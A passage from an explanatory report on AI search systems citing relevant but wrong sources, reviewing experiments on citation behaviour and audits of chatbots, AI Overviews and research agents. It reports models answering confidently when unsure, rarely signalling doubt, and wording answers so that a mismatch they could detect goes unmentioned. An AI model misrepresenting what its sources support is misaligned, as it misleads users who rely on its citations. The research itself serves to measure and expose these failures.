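Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because the passage now contains the claim's words and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. This defence is weak but not absurd in the Joker example, where the summary mentions the Joker and then ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often the defence applies. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, where a model may pay more attention to them. Wallat and colleagues point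 out that their own test assumes the planted words don't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

Shallow citation, in which a model chooses sources by matching words, is a problem even if the answers are faithful. An adjacent document shares most of its words with the intended source, so the model could easily cite the wrong one.

### Inside one model

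Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. Of the models in Abbas and colleagues' study, this one answered from memory most often. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching. Each layer of a model produces intermediate values, called activations, for every token. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different behaviour, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If it does, those activations help cause the behaviour.

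Here the two inputs asked the same question but came with different documents. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the supporting document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the distractor stated an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

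score = (patched − distractor) / (supporting − distractor)

If the preference for a bracket is 4 with the supporting document, −2 with the distractor and 1 after a patch, the patch restored 3 of the 6 points of difference, so the score is 0.5.

The entity's name mattered a great deal. The model's first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, which affects how the model represents "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet copying the activation at that one word between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activation seems to record that the document mentions the same name. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but restoring a single one typically brought back only 10% to 30%, so several conditions probably have to hold at once.

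If the model cited a document because it had found the answer there, its representation of the answer, "Kampala", should be among the most important influences on the citation, but it was not. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside writing the answer. A 20% increase in the strength of the components they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct, which supports this. But they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also patched only one small model, with one document at a time and questions of a single form.

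Matching names should prevent some retrieval substitution. A document about empagliflozin doesn't contain the word "ertugliflozin", so a model that relied only on matching the drug's name would not cite it to answer a question about ertugliflozin. Models do sometimes cite the wrong drug's trial, perhaps because other names match, such as the disease. Matching names also doesn't help when the name is right and something else is wrong, as with last year's wage in California, another version of Node.js, or another man with the surname MacIsaac. Van Dort and Heuss's experiment doesn't show what the model does with a document about the right entity and the wrong year, because its distractors were all about other entities.

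### Layout and position

How a document is presented also affects how often a model cites it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions using web search and saved the full record of each search. For 113 questions, they picked two documents from the same search that supported the same fact. They rewrote one either as plain prose or with headings and lists, and placed it either above or below the other. They kept the rest of the record the same and had the model rewrite only its final answer.

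The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.69, and the rival document lost almost no citations. It is less clear whether structure helps a document get cited at all. The share of answers citing the document rose by 4.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −1.4 to 10.4. The two versions also differed slightly in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the words identical and only broke the prose into a list, the results were inconsistent.

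A document's position in the search results affected its chance of being cited less than it first appeared to. In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, but search engines tend to put better pages first. Moving a document above its rival raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and by 0.0 points in a further test with 56 pairs.

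Chance also affected whether the model cited the document. When Selvam and Ghosh reran identical inputs, the result changed in 15% of cases. A single before-and-after comparison with a commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence that editing a page changed whether the chatbot cited it.

Both documents in each pair were meant to support the fact, so the study is about how a model divides citations between suitable sources. It did not test whether a neatly formatted page about the wrong year would draw citations away from a plainer page about the right one. It also measured only visible citations, and a document can gain citations without gaining influence on the answer.

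### Rewording the adjacent document

When the model takes its answer from an adjacent document, the user would notice the difference unless the wording hid it. The table shows four ways the wording can hide it.

| Change | What the source supports | Wording in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the subject | Empagliflozin lowered cardiovascular deaths by 38% | Ertugliflozin lowered cardiovascular deaths by 38% |
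| Widening the scope | Empagliflozin lowered cardiovascular deaths by 38% | Drugs of this class lower cardiovascular deaths by 38% |
| Dropping the date | California's minimum wage was $10 an hour on January 1, 2016 | California's minimum wage was $10 an hour |
| Presenting an analogy as a finding | Ertugliflozin works like empagliflozin, so it may also lower cardiovascular deaths | Trials show that ertugliflozin lowers cardiovascular deaths |

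Dropping the date is probably the hardest of these to spot, because every word of the answer can appear in the source, whereas renaming introduces a name that the source may not contain.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects real examples of answers that go further than their sources. One answer made a claim about status epilepticus patients in general but cited a trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a kind of prolonged seizure. This would be retrieval substitution if the user had asked about adults. Another answer stated that men were more susceptible to a historical plague, but the passage it cited said only that they may have been. The researchers selected the examples to test automatic judges and left out claims about the wrong entity, so the collection illustrates the wording but not how common it is.

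Classifications of these errors don't always treat renaming as the more serious one. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and the quotations offered for them, separates "scope inflation" from "unsupported addition". A claim inflates the scope if it loosens or drops a condition in the quotation. It makes an unsupported addition if it replaces the condition with one the quotation never mentions, which the grading instructions describe as a gap in coverage, not dishonesty. By that rule, crediting a whole class of drugs with empagliflozin's result is scope inflation, while crediting ertugliflozin with it is only a gap in coverage. For a patient who takes ertugliflozin, the second error seems more serious. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which classifies the failures of search agents, has a more fitting label, "Entity-Relation Misbinding", for relevant facts that an agent attaches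 to the wrong entity, time or work.

Fewer experiments are relevant to this rewording than to post-rationalization. The lazy grounding experiment gives the clearest evidence that the answer itself can come from an adjacent document, because agents gave the neighbouring answer even to some questions they had answered correctly without the planted pages. But Zhang and colleagues scored only the final answers, not how the agents worded or cited them.

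Caruzzo and colleagues examined attribution and found that the misattribution disappeared when they removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs. This is consistent with a model copying from the adjacent document, but it doesn't fully rule out recall from training. If a model had recalled empagliflozin's 38% from training, the same answer would have counted as misattribution when the trial report was present and as invention when it was absent.

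The best evidence on the wording comes from Zyskind (2026), *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, which also tested much newer models. Zyskind asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied a research question. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers, which Zyskind excluded from the search, so the models could find only related work. One question was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6-Sol replied that this had been substantially studied and cited a paper on simulating privacy decisions. That paper had tested other settings and used much more of each person's history.

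On these 40 questions, the models described a cited paper 43 times as answering the question or all but one part of it. An independent check of the papers found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to compare each paper with the question separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. So the models could usually detect the mismatch, but their answers didn't mention it. On another set of questions, which Zyskind made by altering published ones, the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so they weren't rejecting everything.

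Zyskind also tested what caused the wording by taking altered questions that remained open and replacing only the closest paper with one that merely shared the topic. The share of answers that made the question sound partly studied, or left its status unclear, fell from 61% to 33%. The replacement changed the models' conclusions much less. When they had to give a plain yes or no, they called the question unstudied 97% of the time with the closest paper and 91% without it.

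Unlike in the drug example, these answers exaggerate how much a related paper covers, which is milder than reporting its result as the answer, and many admit that the exact question is open. AI models also did the labelling. Still, across 22 models that received the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers were no plainer about it and differed more from their judgments.

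A model can also recall the adjacent document from memory. After Zyskind removed the closest paper, some models named it anyway, and 81% of those answers hedged about whether the question was open, compared with 17% of the other answers. A model can therefore confuse two studies even when the search returned neither.

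## How often do AI search products get the source wrong?

Audits of AI search products report error rates from about 10% to more than 60%, but none of them counts retrieval substitution separately. The figures also include invented links, missing citations, misread pages, and correct answers with one unsupported detail. The closest to a direct count is a February 2026 test of six chatbots on the day's news. About 4% of all their answers were wrong because the chatbot relied on a relevant source with different details.

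Substitution by definition changes the answer, so a correct answer doesn't count as substitution, however poor its citations are. The rate of substitution in an audit therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which can be much lower than the headline figure.

### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that they randomly selected ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and picked an excerpt from each article by hand. They gave each excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

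The researchers tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a beta version of Grok 3. They checked by hand whether each response gave the right article, publisher and URL. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer.

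Naming the wrong article is the error most like substitution. DeepSeek credited excerpts to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. If it found and named another newspaper's report of the same event, that report would be an adjacent document. But CJR doesn't break down the 115 cases, and some of the wrong sources may have had little to do with the excerpt.

Many of the other errors were clearly not retrieval substitution. In 200 responses, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages rather than to real documents about the wrong thing. For three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies of the articles. This deprives the newspaper of credit and visitors, but a reader who follows the link still finds the right text.

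Some publishers block the crawlers of some AI companies, so a tool may not have had access to the original article. The researchers expected the tools to decline in those cases. Most of them answered anyway, much as the agents in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment did when the right article was missing from the index. Copilot was the exception and declined more queries than it answered. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

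People rarely ask a chatbot where a paragraph came from, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the 60% figure. The researchers also ran each query only once, and the same tool might have answered differently on a second run.

### Sourcing problems in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" In each prompt, the broadcaster also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated the responses for accuracy, sourcing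 and several other qualities.

The study covered about 3,000 responses, including answers to extra questions that individual broadcasters had added. Of the 2,709 responses to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, 31% had a significant sourcing issue, and 20% had a significant accuracy issue.

A response had a significant sourcing issue if it cited a page that didn't support its claim, cited nothing, or made a false or uncheckable statement about where its information came from. Gemini failed in this way in 72% of its responses, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. The combined rate for the three assistants other than Gemini was about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its responses, which accounts for much of the difference. By these rates, Gemini supplied 57% of the responses with a significant sourcing issue, but only a quarter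 of all responses.

Gemini also often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed a statement to CBC News but linked to NPR, an American broadcaster. None of its five sources was from CBC. The attribution was false, but this isn't substitution as this report uses the term, because NPR's page was about the right fires.

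The best examples of substitution involve dates, and the EBU lists them under accuracy rather than sourcing. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 election, although Portugal had held another one a month before RTP asked.

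The 31% can't serve as an upper limit on substitution because it may leave out cases like the bird flu answer. The old article presumably did report a trial under way in Oxford, so a journalist who checked only whether the source supported the sentence could have passed it. The 20% with significant accuracy problems is a better upper limit, although some journalists may have rated a substitution as a minor issue.

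That 20% also includes misreadings of the right source. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man was exonerated, but the BBC article it cited said the new investigation had begun during his appeal.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and their developers have since replaced both models. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% and 31% figures in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters had collected the responses.

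### Google's AI Overviews and the missing denominators

AI Overviews have had more audits than most products because people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran the most widely reported test at the request of *The New York Times*. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*.

Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. It ran the searches in October 2025, when AI Overviews used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview's answer was correct, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported each claim.

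Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the overviews in the second round because it couldn't reliably collect the text and sources of the rest. Of the overviews it assessed, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources.

The newspaper's report reached many more readers than Oumi's own account, but it gave different denominators. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of that report, reports that each round used 4,326 searches and that 37% of correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3 lacked full support. According to Webb, those percentages come from just 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds, and they are shares of all 158 overviews, including the incorrect ones. The last column of the table converts them into shares of the correct answers.

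| Sample | Correct, fully supported | Correct, at least one unsupported claim | Incorrect | Share of correct answers without full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, all 1,609 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 2, paired 158 | 52% | 37% | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini 3, paired 158 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 60% |

The share of correct answers without full support rose from 42% to 60%. The newspaper understated both figures, but the increase it reported was about the same size. That increase amounts to only about 30 overviews. Accuracy on the same questions improved from 89% to 94%.

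"Fully supported" is a strict standard because one unsupported side detail is enough for an overview to fail. The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, or about three each, and the sources supported 67% of those claims. If every claim had an independent 67% chance of support, an overview with three claims would pass 30% of the time and one with five claims 14% of the time. A system that writes longer answers will therefore score worse on this measure even if each claim is just as reliable.

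At most 9% of the overviews could have substitution in the main answer, because only 9% were incorrect. Many more overviews were correct but included an unsupported claim. Their main answers can't be substitutions, although a side detail could still come from the wrong page. In Oumi's model-based check, the cited text supported about half of the claims in the incorrect overviews. Those supported claims could be wrong answers copied from an adjacent document, or they could be accurate side details.

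The newspaper describes two incorrect answers in detail, and neither is a clear case of substitution. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in May 1986. The overview's sources were a Facebook post without the date, a travel blog with vague information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. The other overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the hall's website, which lists him as a member, so the search had found the right page and the model misreported it.

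### Google's objections and the limits of the test

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that OpenAI's benchmark contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter as many questions.

Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. This reasonably answers the complaint about errors in the benchmark. Those errors would in any case affect only the accuracy figure, not whether the cited text supports a claim. The similar scores don't answer the complaint about realism, because both versions consist of the same kind of trivia question. Google's users may well get more accurate overviews for common searches than for obscure facts.

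Other critics asked how one AI model could judge another. Webb points to a manual check that found no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate overviews. The sample is small, and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that its model works.

The more serious limit is that the model was given only part of each cited page. Many of Google's citations link to a particular passage within a page. Oumi assessed only overviews whose citations were all of this kind, and checked the claims against just those passages and each page's title and address. A fact from the next paragraph of the same page would count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may use other text on the page, or sources it doesn't show. The true share of unsupported claims is therefore probably lower than a third.

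*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked claims against the cited pages as a whole and found far fewer problems. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and overviews appeared for 13.7% of them. Of 98,020 claims in those overviews, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address another 7.0%.

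*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate. The researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions between September 16 and 18, 2026, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

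Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of Oumi's checking model, so their work is also an outside test of it. People who checked 100 statements by hand disagreed with the model on 19, and for 16 of those they found support the model had missed. The 56.7% figure corrects for this. Oumi used a newer version, which may be better, but if it also tends to miss support, Oumi's results make Google's citations look worse than they are.

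These three audits of AI Overviews in one year found that 33% of claims were unsupported in February, 11% in March and April, and about 43% in September. The figures are poor evidence of how the product changed over the year, because the researchers used different questions (trivia, trending searches and long health queries, respectively), checking methods and amounts of source text.

None of the three separates substitution from other unsupported claims. An overview that gave empagliflozin's 38% without naming the drug could pass in all three. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against the doctors' criteria and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements, so a support score can't replace a check on whether the source answers the question.

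### Relevant sources with different details

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting substitution because it sorts wrong answers by cause. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a language model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Six models with web search each answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers. An answer was correct if it matched the BBC's report, whichever source the model had used.

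The models were right 88.1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and GPT-4o mini (69.0%). Three AI judges assigned each of the 1,497 errors to one of eight categories. The table shows the categories most relevant to substitution, first as a share of the errors and then as a share of all answers.

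| Cause of the error | Errors | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: found nothing sufficiently relevant | 581 | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Source divergence: used a relevant source with different details | 490 | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong entity | 67 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier | 23 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

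Suzgun and colleagues call the errors in the second row "smart wrong" answers, because the model correctly reports a source that is about something slightly different from the question. For example, a model might give a country's crude oil imports when asked for its total imports. Some retrieval failures also fit this description. In Russian, models often found an article about another event involving the same person or topic and answered from that. If every error in the table were a substitution, the rate would be 9.4% of all answers.

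The 3.9% is an average over very different models. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, made more than 40% of the errors. Gemini 3 Flash gave wrong answers for any reason only 4.4% of the time, so its substitution rate must have been below that.

The published sample responses also show that a wrong answer from a different source can have several explanations. In one of the clearest cases of substitution, the BBC put US tariff revenue in 2025 at $240 billion, but Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion. One of its sources gave $320 billion as an annualized rate, meaning what a full year at the current pace would bring in, and another gave it as the total for customs and excise duties. Gemini had also found an estimate of $240 billion a year but used the larger number.

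Another question asked for the size of a land grant that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered from 1813. The correct answer was about 2 hectares. Grok 4 found that grant, which its sources described as 5 acres, but answered with the size of a second grant, 350 acres, or about 141 hectares. Its search had already found the right person and the right figure, so a better search would not have helped.

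In other cases the sources may disagree. BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, while GPT-5 answered 10%, based on another website. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the difference to English-language reports with a different scope and date. But the question didn't specify a scope or date, so a user would have had little reason to prefer the BBC's figure.

News also changes quickly. The BBC's Arabic service reported that Morocco had evacuated about 180,000 people from the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, which may have been an earlier count. That number wasn't among the answer options, and GPT-5 chose 10,000. Neither the BBC nor the reports GPT-5 cited supported that figure.

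Sometimes the answer key is doubtful. The BBC gave an audience of 125 million for Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro found roughly that figure for the game and answered 135 million for the show, which was marked wrong. If Gemini's sources were right, the BBC had confused the game's audience with the show's. Grok 4 calculated from season-by-season figures that the television series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged 4.95 million viewers, and was also marked wrong because the BBC had written "about six million".

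How the errors were sorted by cause is also uncertain. All three judges agreed on the cause in only 54.5% of cases. In 9.4%, they gave three different answers, and a fixed order of priority decided the category.

### Languages, options and false premises

The same models were 79% accurate in Hindi and between 89% and 91% accurate in the other five languages. When answering questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. English articles on the same topic often reported different details, and source divergence caused 38.5% of the Hindi errors. Part of the gap comes from the topics BBC Hindi covers. The researchers also sent their queries from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages.

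Access to the BBC may also have mattered. GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited it in fewer than 1% of their answers, possibly because the BBC restricts AI crawlers. These models could still find most facts elsewhere, but when only the BBC had reported a detail, the best they could find was a related article.

The multiple-choice format probably understates the error rate. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them. If a third of the additional errors also came from relevant sources with different details, the rate would be closer to 10% of answers than 4%. However, nobody sorted the additional errors by cause, and some were refusals, because the judges counted "I could not find" as incorrect when there were no options.

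Questions with a mistake in them lowered scores more. The researchers changed one detail in some of the English questions and added the option to reject the premise. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. One question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but it was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 looked up the son and gave his name without mentioning that he was alive.

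### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table compares the audits' main results. The last column gives the highest possible rate of substitution in the main answer, given each audit's figures.

| Audit | Products and date | Rate | Share of what | Counted as an error | Upper limit on substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | Eight search tools, February 2025 | Over 60% | 1,600 requests to identify an article | Incorrect identification or link | No useful limit |
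| EBU | Four free assistants, May–June 2025 | 31% | 2,709 responses | Unsupported, missing or false sourcing | About 20% |
| Webb | AI Overviews with Gemini 3, February 2026 | 61% | 1,609 overviews | Wrong answer or any unsupported claim | 9% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Six models with search, February 2026 | 11.9% | 12,600 multiple-choice answers | Option that differs from the BBC's report | 9.4% |
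| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | 11.0% | 98,020 claims | Claim without support in the cited pages | Unknown |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | About 43% | 12,175 statements with a readable source | Statement without support in the cited pages | Unknown |

Averaging the six rates would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. Suppose an overview makes ten claims and its sources support nine of them. The overview fails by Webb's measure, so its error rate is 100%. Its error rate is 10% by Xu and colleagues' measure, and 0% on an accuracy test if it also answers the question correctly.

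Weighting the audits by size would not solve this, because about three-quarters of the weight would go to the 98,020 claims about trending searches, and none of the audits drew its questions from a representative sample of what people ask. In the false-premise test, changing one detail in each question took GPT-5 from mostly reliable to mostly unreliable, which shows how much the choice of questions matters.

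Test results may not apply to the consumer product, because researchers often test a model through a developer's programming interface, and the product may search differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, compared the two. Through the interface, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only 50.3% of 380 requests and cited 21 different English-language websites, while ChatGPT cited 641. Google's two systems were much closer, at 457 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 468 for AI Overviews. Suzgun and colleagues also used programming interfaces, so their result for GPT-5 may not match what ChatGPT's users saw in February.

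Only two of these audits tested the same assistants twice, so evidence of a trend is limited. Among responses that BBC journalists evaluated, the share with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The samples were small (362 and 237 responses), and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between the two rounds. In Oumi's 158 paired searches, the answers became more accurate but their citations became less complete. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these comparisons, and neither audit measured whether substitution itself had become more or less common.

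## Do research agents that search for longer make fewer such errors?

Nobody has measured whether longer searches make retrieval substitution less common. Longer searches can help an agent find more of the right documents, but when researchers raised the search limit for two models, the cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims.

A research agent is a search agent that writes a long report with citations, like the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini. It may run dozens of searches for one report, which gives it more chances to find the intended source. But it also takes more steps, and a claim can become separated from its source at each one.

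### From plan to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research agents called AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among sub-agents, which are language models with different instructions. The details vary, but the steps are roughly these:

1. A planner turns the user's request into an outline. The outline can lose the drug's name, just as a rewritten search query can.
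2. A searcher queries the web and cuts the pages down to summaries or verbatim snippets. A snippet can keep the 38% and lose the name of the drug.
3. A researcher combines this material into notes with citations. With two trials in front of it, it can put one trial's figure beside the other's link.
4. An orchestrator merges the notes into a report. Two notes with a link each may become one sentence with a single link.
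5. The orchestrator edits the draft, often several times. It may drop a qualifier or move a sentence away from its citation.

Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people whisper it down a line. AI-Q's orchestrator works from the researchers' notes, not from the web pages, so it is unlikely to detect when a note names the wrong drug.

### Support falls as the search gets longer

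Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on research questions from a set of 130. A program matched each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. Each citation was scored separately on whether the link worked, whether the page matched the sentence's topic, and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts. A language model judged topic and support, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments on support.

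The table shows the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
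| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last score factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the statement, so a true statement with the wrong link fails. A sentence that credits ertugliflozin with empagliflozin's result would have a working link to a page on the right topic and fail only on support. Some substitutions should therefore appear in the gap between the last two columns, which is 46 points for GPT-5.4. Misread pages and mixed-up links also contribute to this gap, and the study doesn't separate the three causes.

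To test the effect of search depth, the researchers limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls (actions such as running a search). The table gives the share of citations where the cited page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
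| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Opus lost 22. The paper's abstract reports the mean of these, 42 points, as an average drop of about 42%. At every depth, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic, so a reader who clicked a few links to see whether they looked relevant would not have noticed the decline.

### Is information overload the cause?

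Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They think a model with many sources still picks relevant pages but has more trouble keeping the facts in them straight. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 tool calls, and ten calls don't return much material. Its score fell by only 9 more points between 10 and 100 calls, and Opus's score hardly changed after 50. If the amount of material were the main problem, we would expect more of the decline to come later.

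A longer search may also lead to a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. A report with 60 supported claims out of 100 scores 60%, lower than the 80% for a report with 8 out of 10, even though it has many more supported claims as well as many more unsupported ones. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each score in this test, so we can't tell whether this happened. The samples at two calls could also be small, since 11 citations out of 14 would give 78.6% and 4 out of 5 would give 80%.

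The scoring could contribute too. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer reports have more of those sentences, their scores would fall even if the model hadn't confused any sources. Something other than depth also evidently moves the scores by several points. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than all but one of its scores in the depth test, while Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than all of its scores in that test.

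In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested a different explanation, that the model sees too little of each source. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote cited briefs on 63 research topics, and Chaganti varied how much of each paper it could read. Going from 400 to 1,500 characters per paper raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58% when the papers came from a search, and from 37% to 58% when the model received papers that experts had cited on the topic.

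So more text helped this model. If an agent shortens each source to make room for more of them, a long search could lower support because the model gets too little of each page. Onweller and colleagues did not test this. Chaganti's result doesn't rule out overload in an agent that has read a hundred pages, though, because 1,500 characters is only a few paragraphs.

When the small model saw 1,500 characters of each paper, it supported its claims equally well whether it had the experts' papers or those found by the search. But when it relied on the search, it cited only about 40% of the experts' papers, however much of each paper it saw. A report can therefore have well-supported claims and still be based on the wrong sources.

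### Which sub-agent introduces the errors?

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three open-source systems on 20 research tasks and sampled up to about 200 sentences from each kind of sub-agent. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, compared each sentence with the material the sub-agent had received. A sentence failed if the material didn't support it, if it relied on uncited information, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete. The table gives the failure rates.

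| Sub-agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, verbatim snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | n/a |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | n/a | 61.6% | n/a |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Sub-agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher wrote a single summary of all the pages from a query and failed 62.0% of the time, while MS-Agent's summarized each page separately and failed 0.9% of the time. This suggests that models lose track of which source a claim came from mainly when they merge documents, a narrower explanation than overload. However, the systems also use different models. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model throughout, and AI-Q uses one for its researcher, so weaker models may explain some of the high rates.

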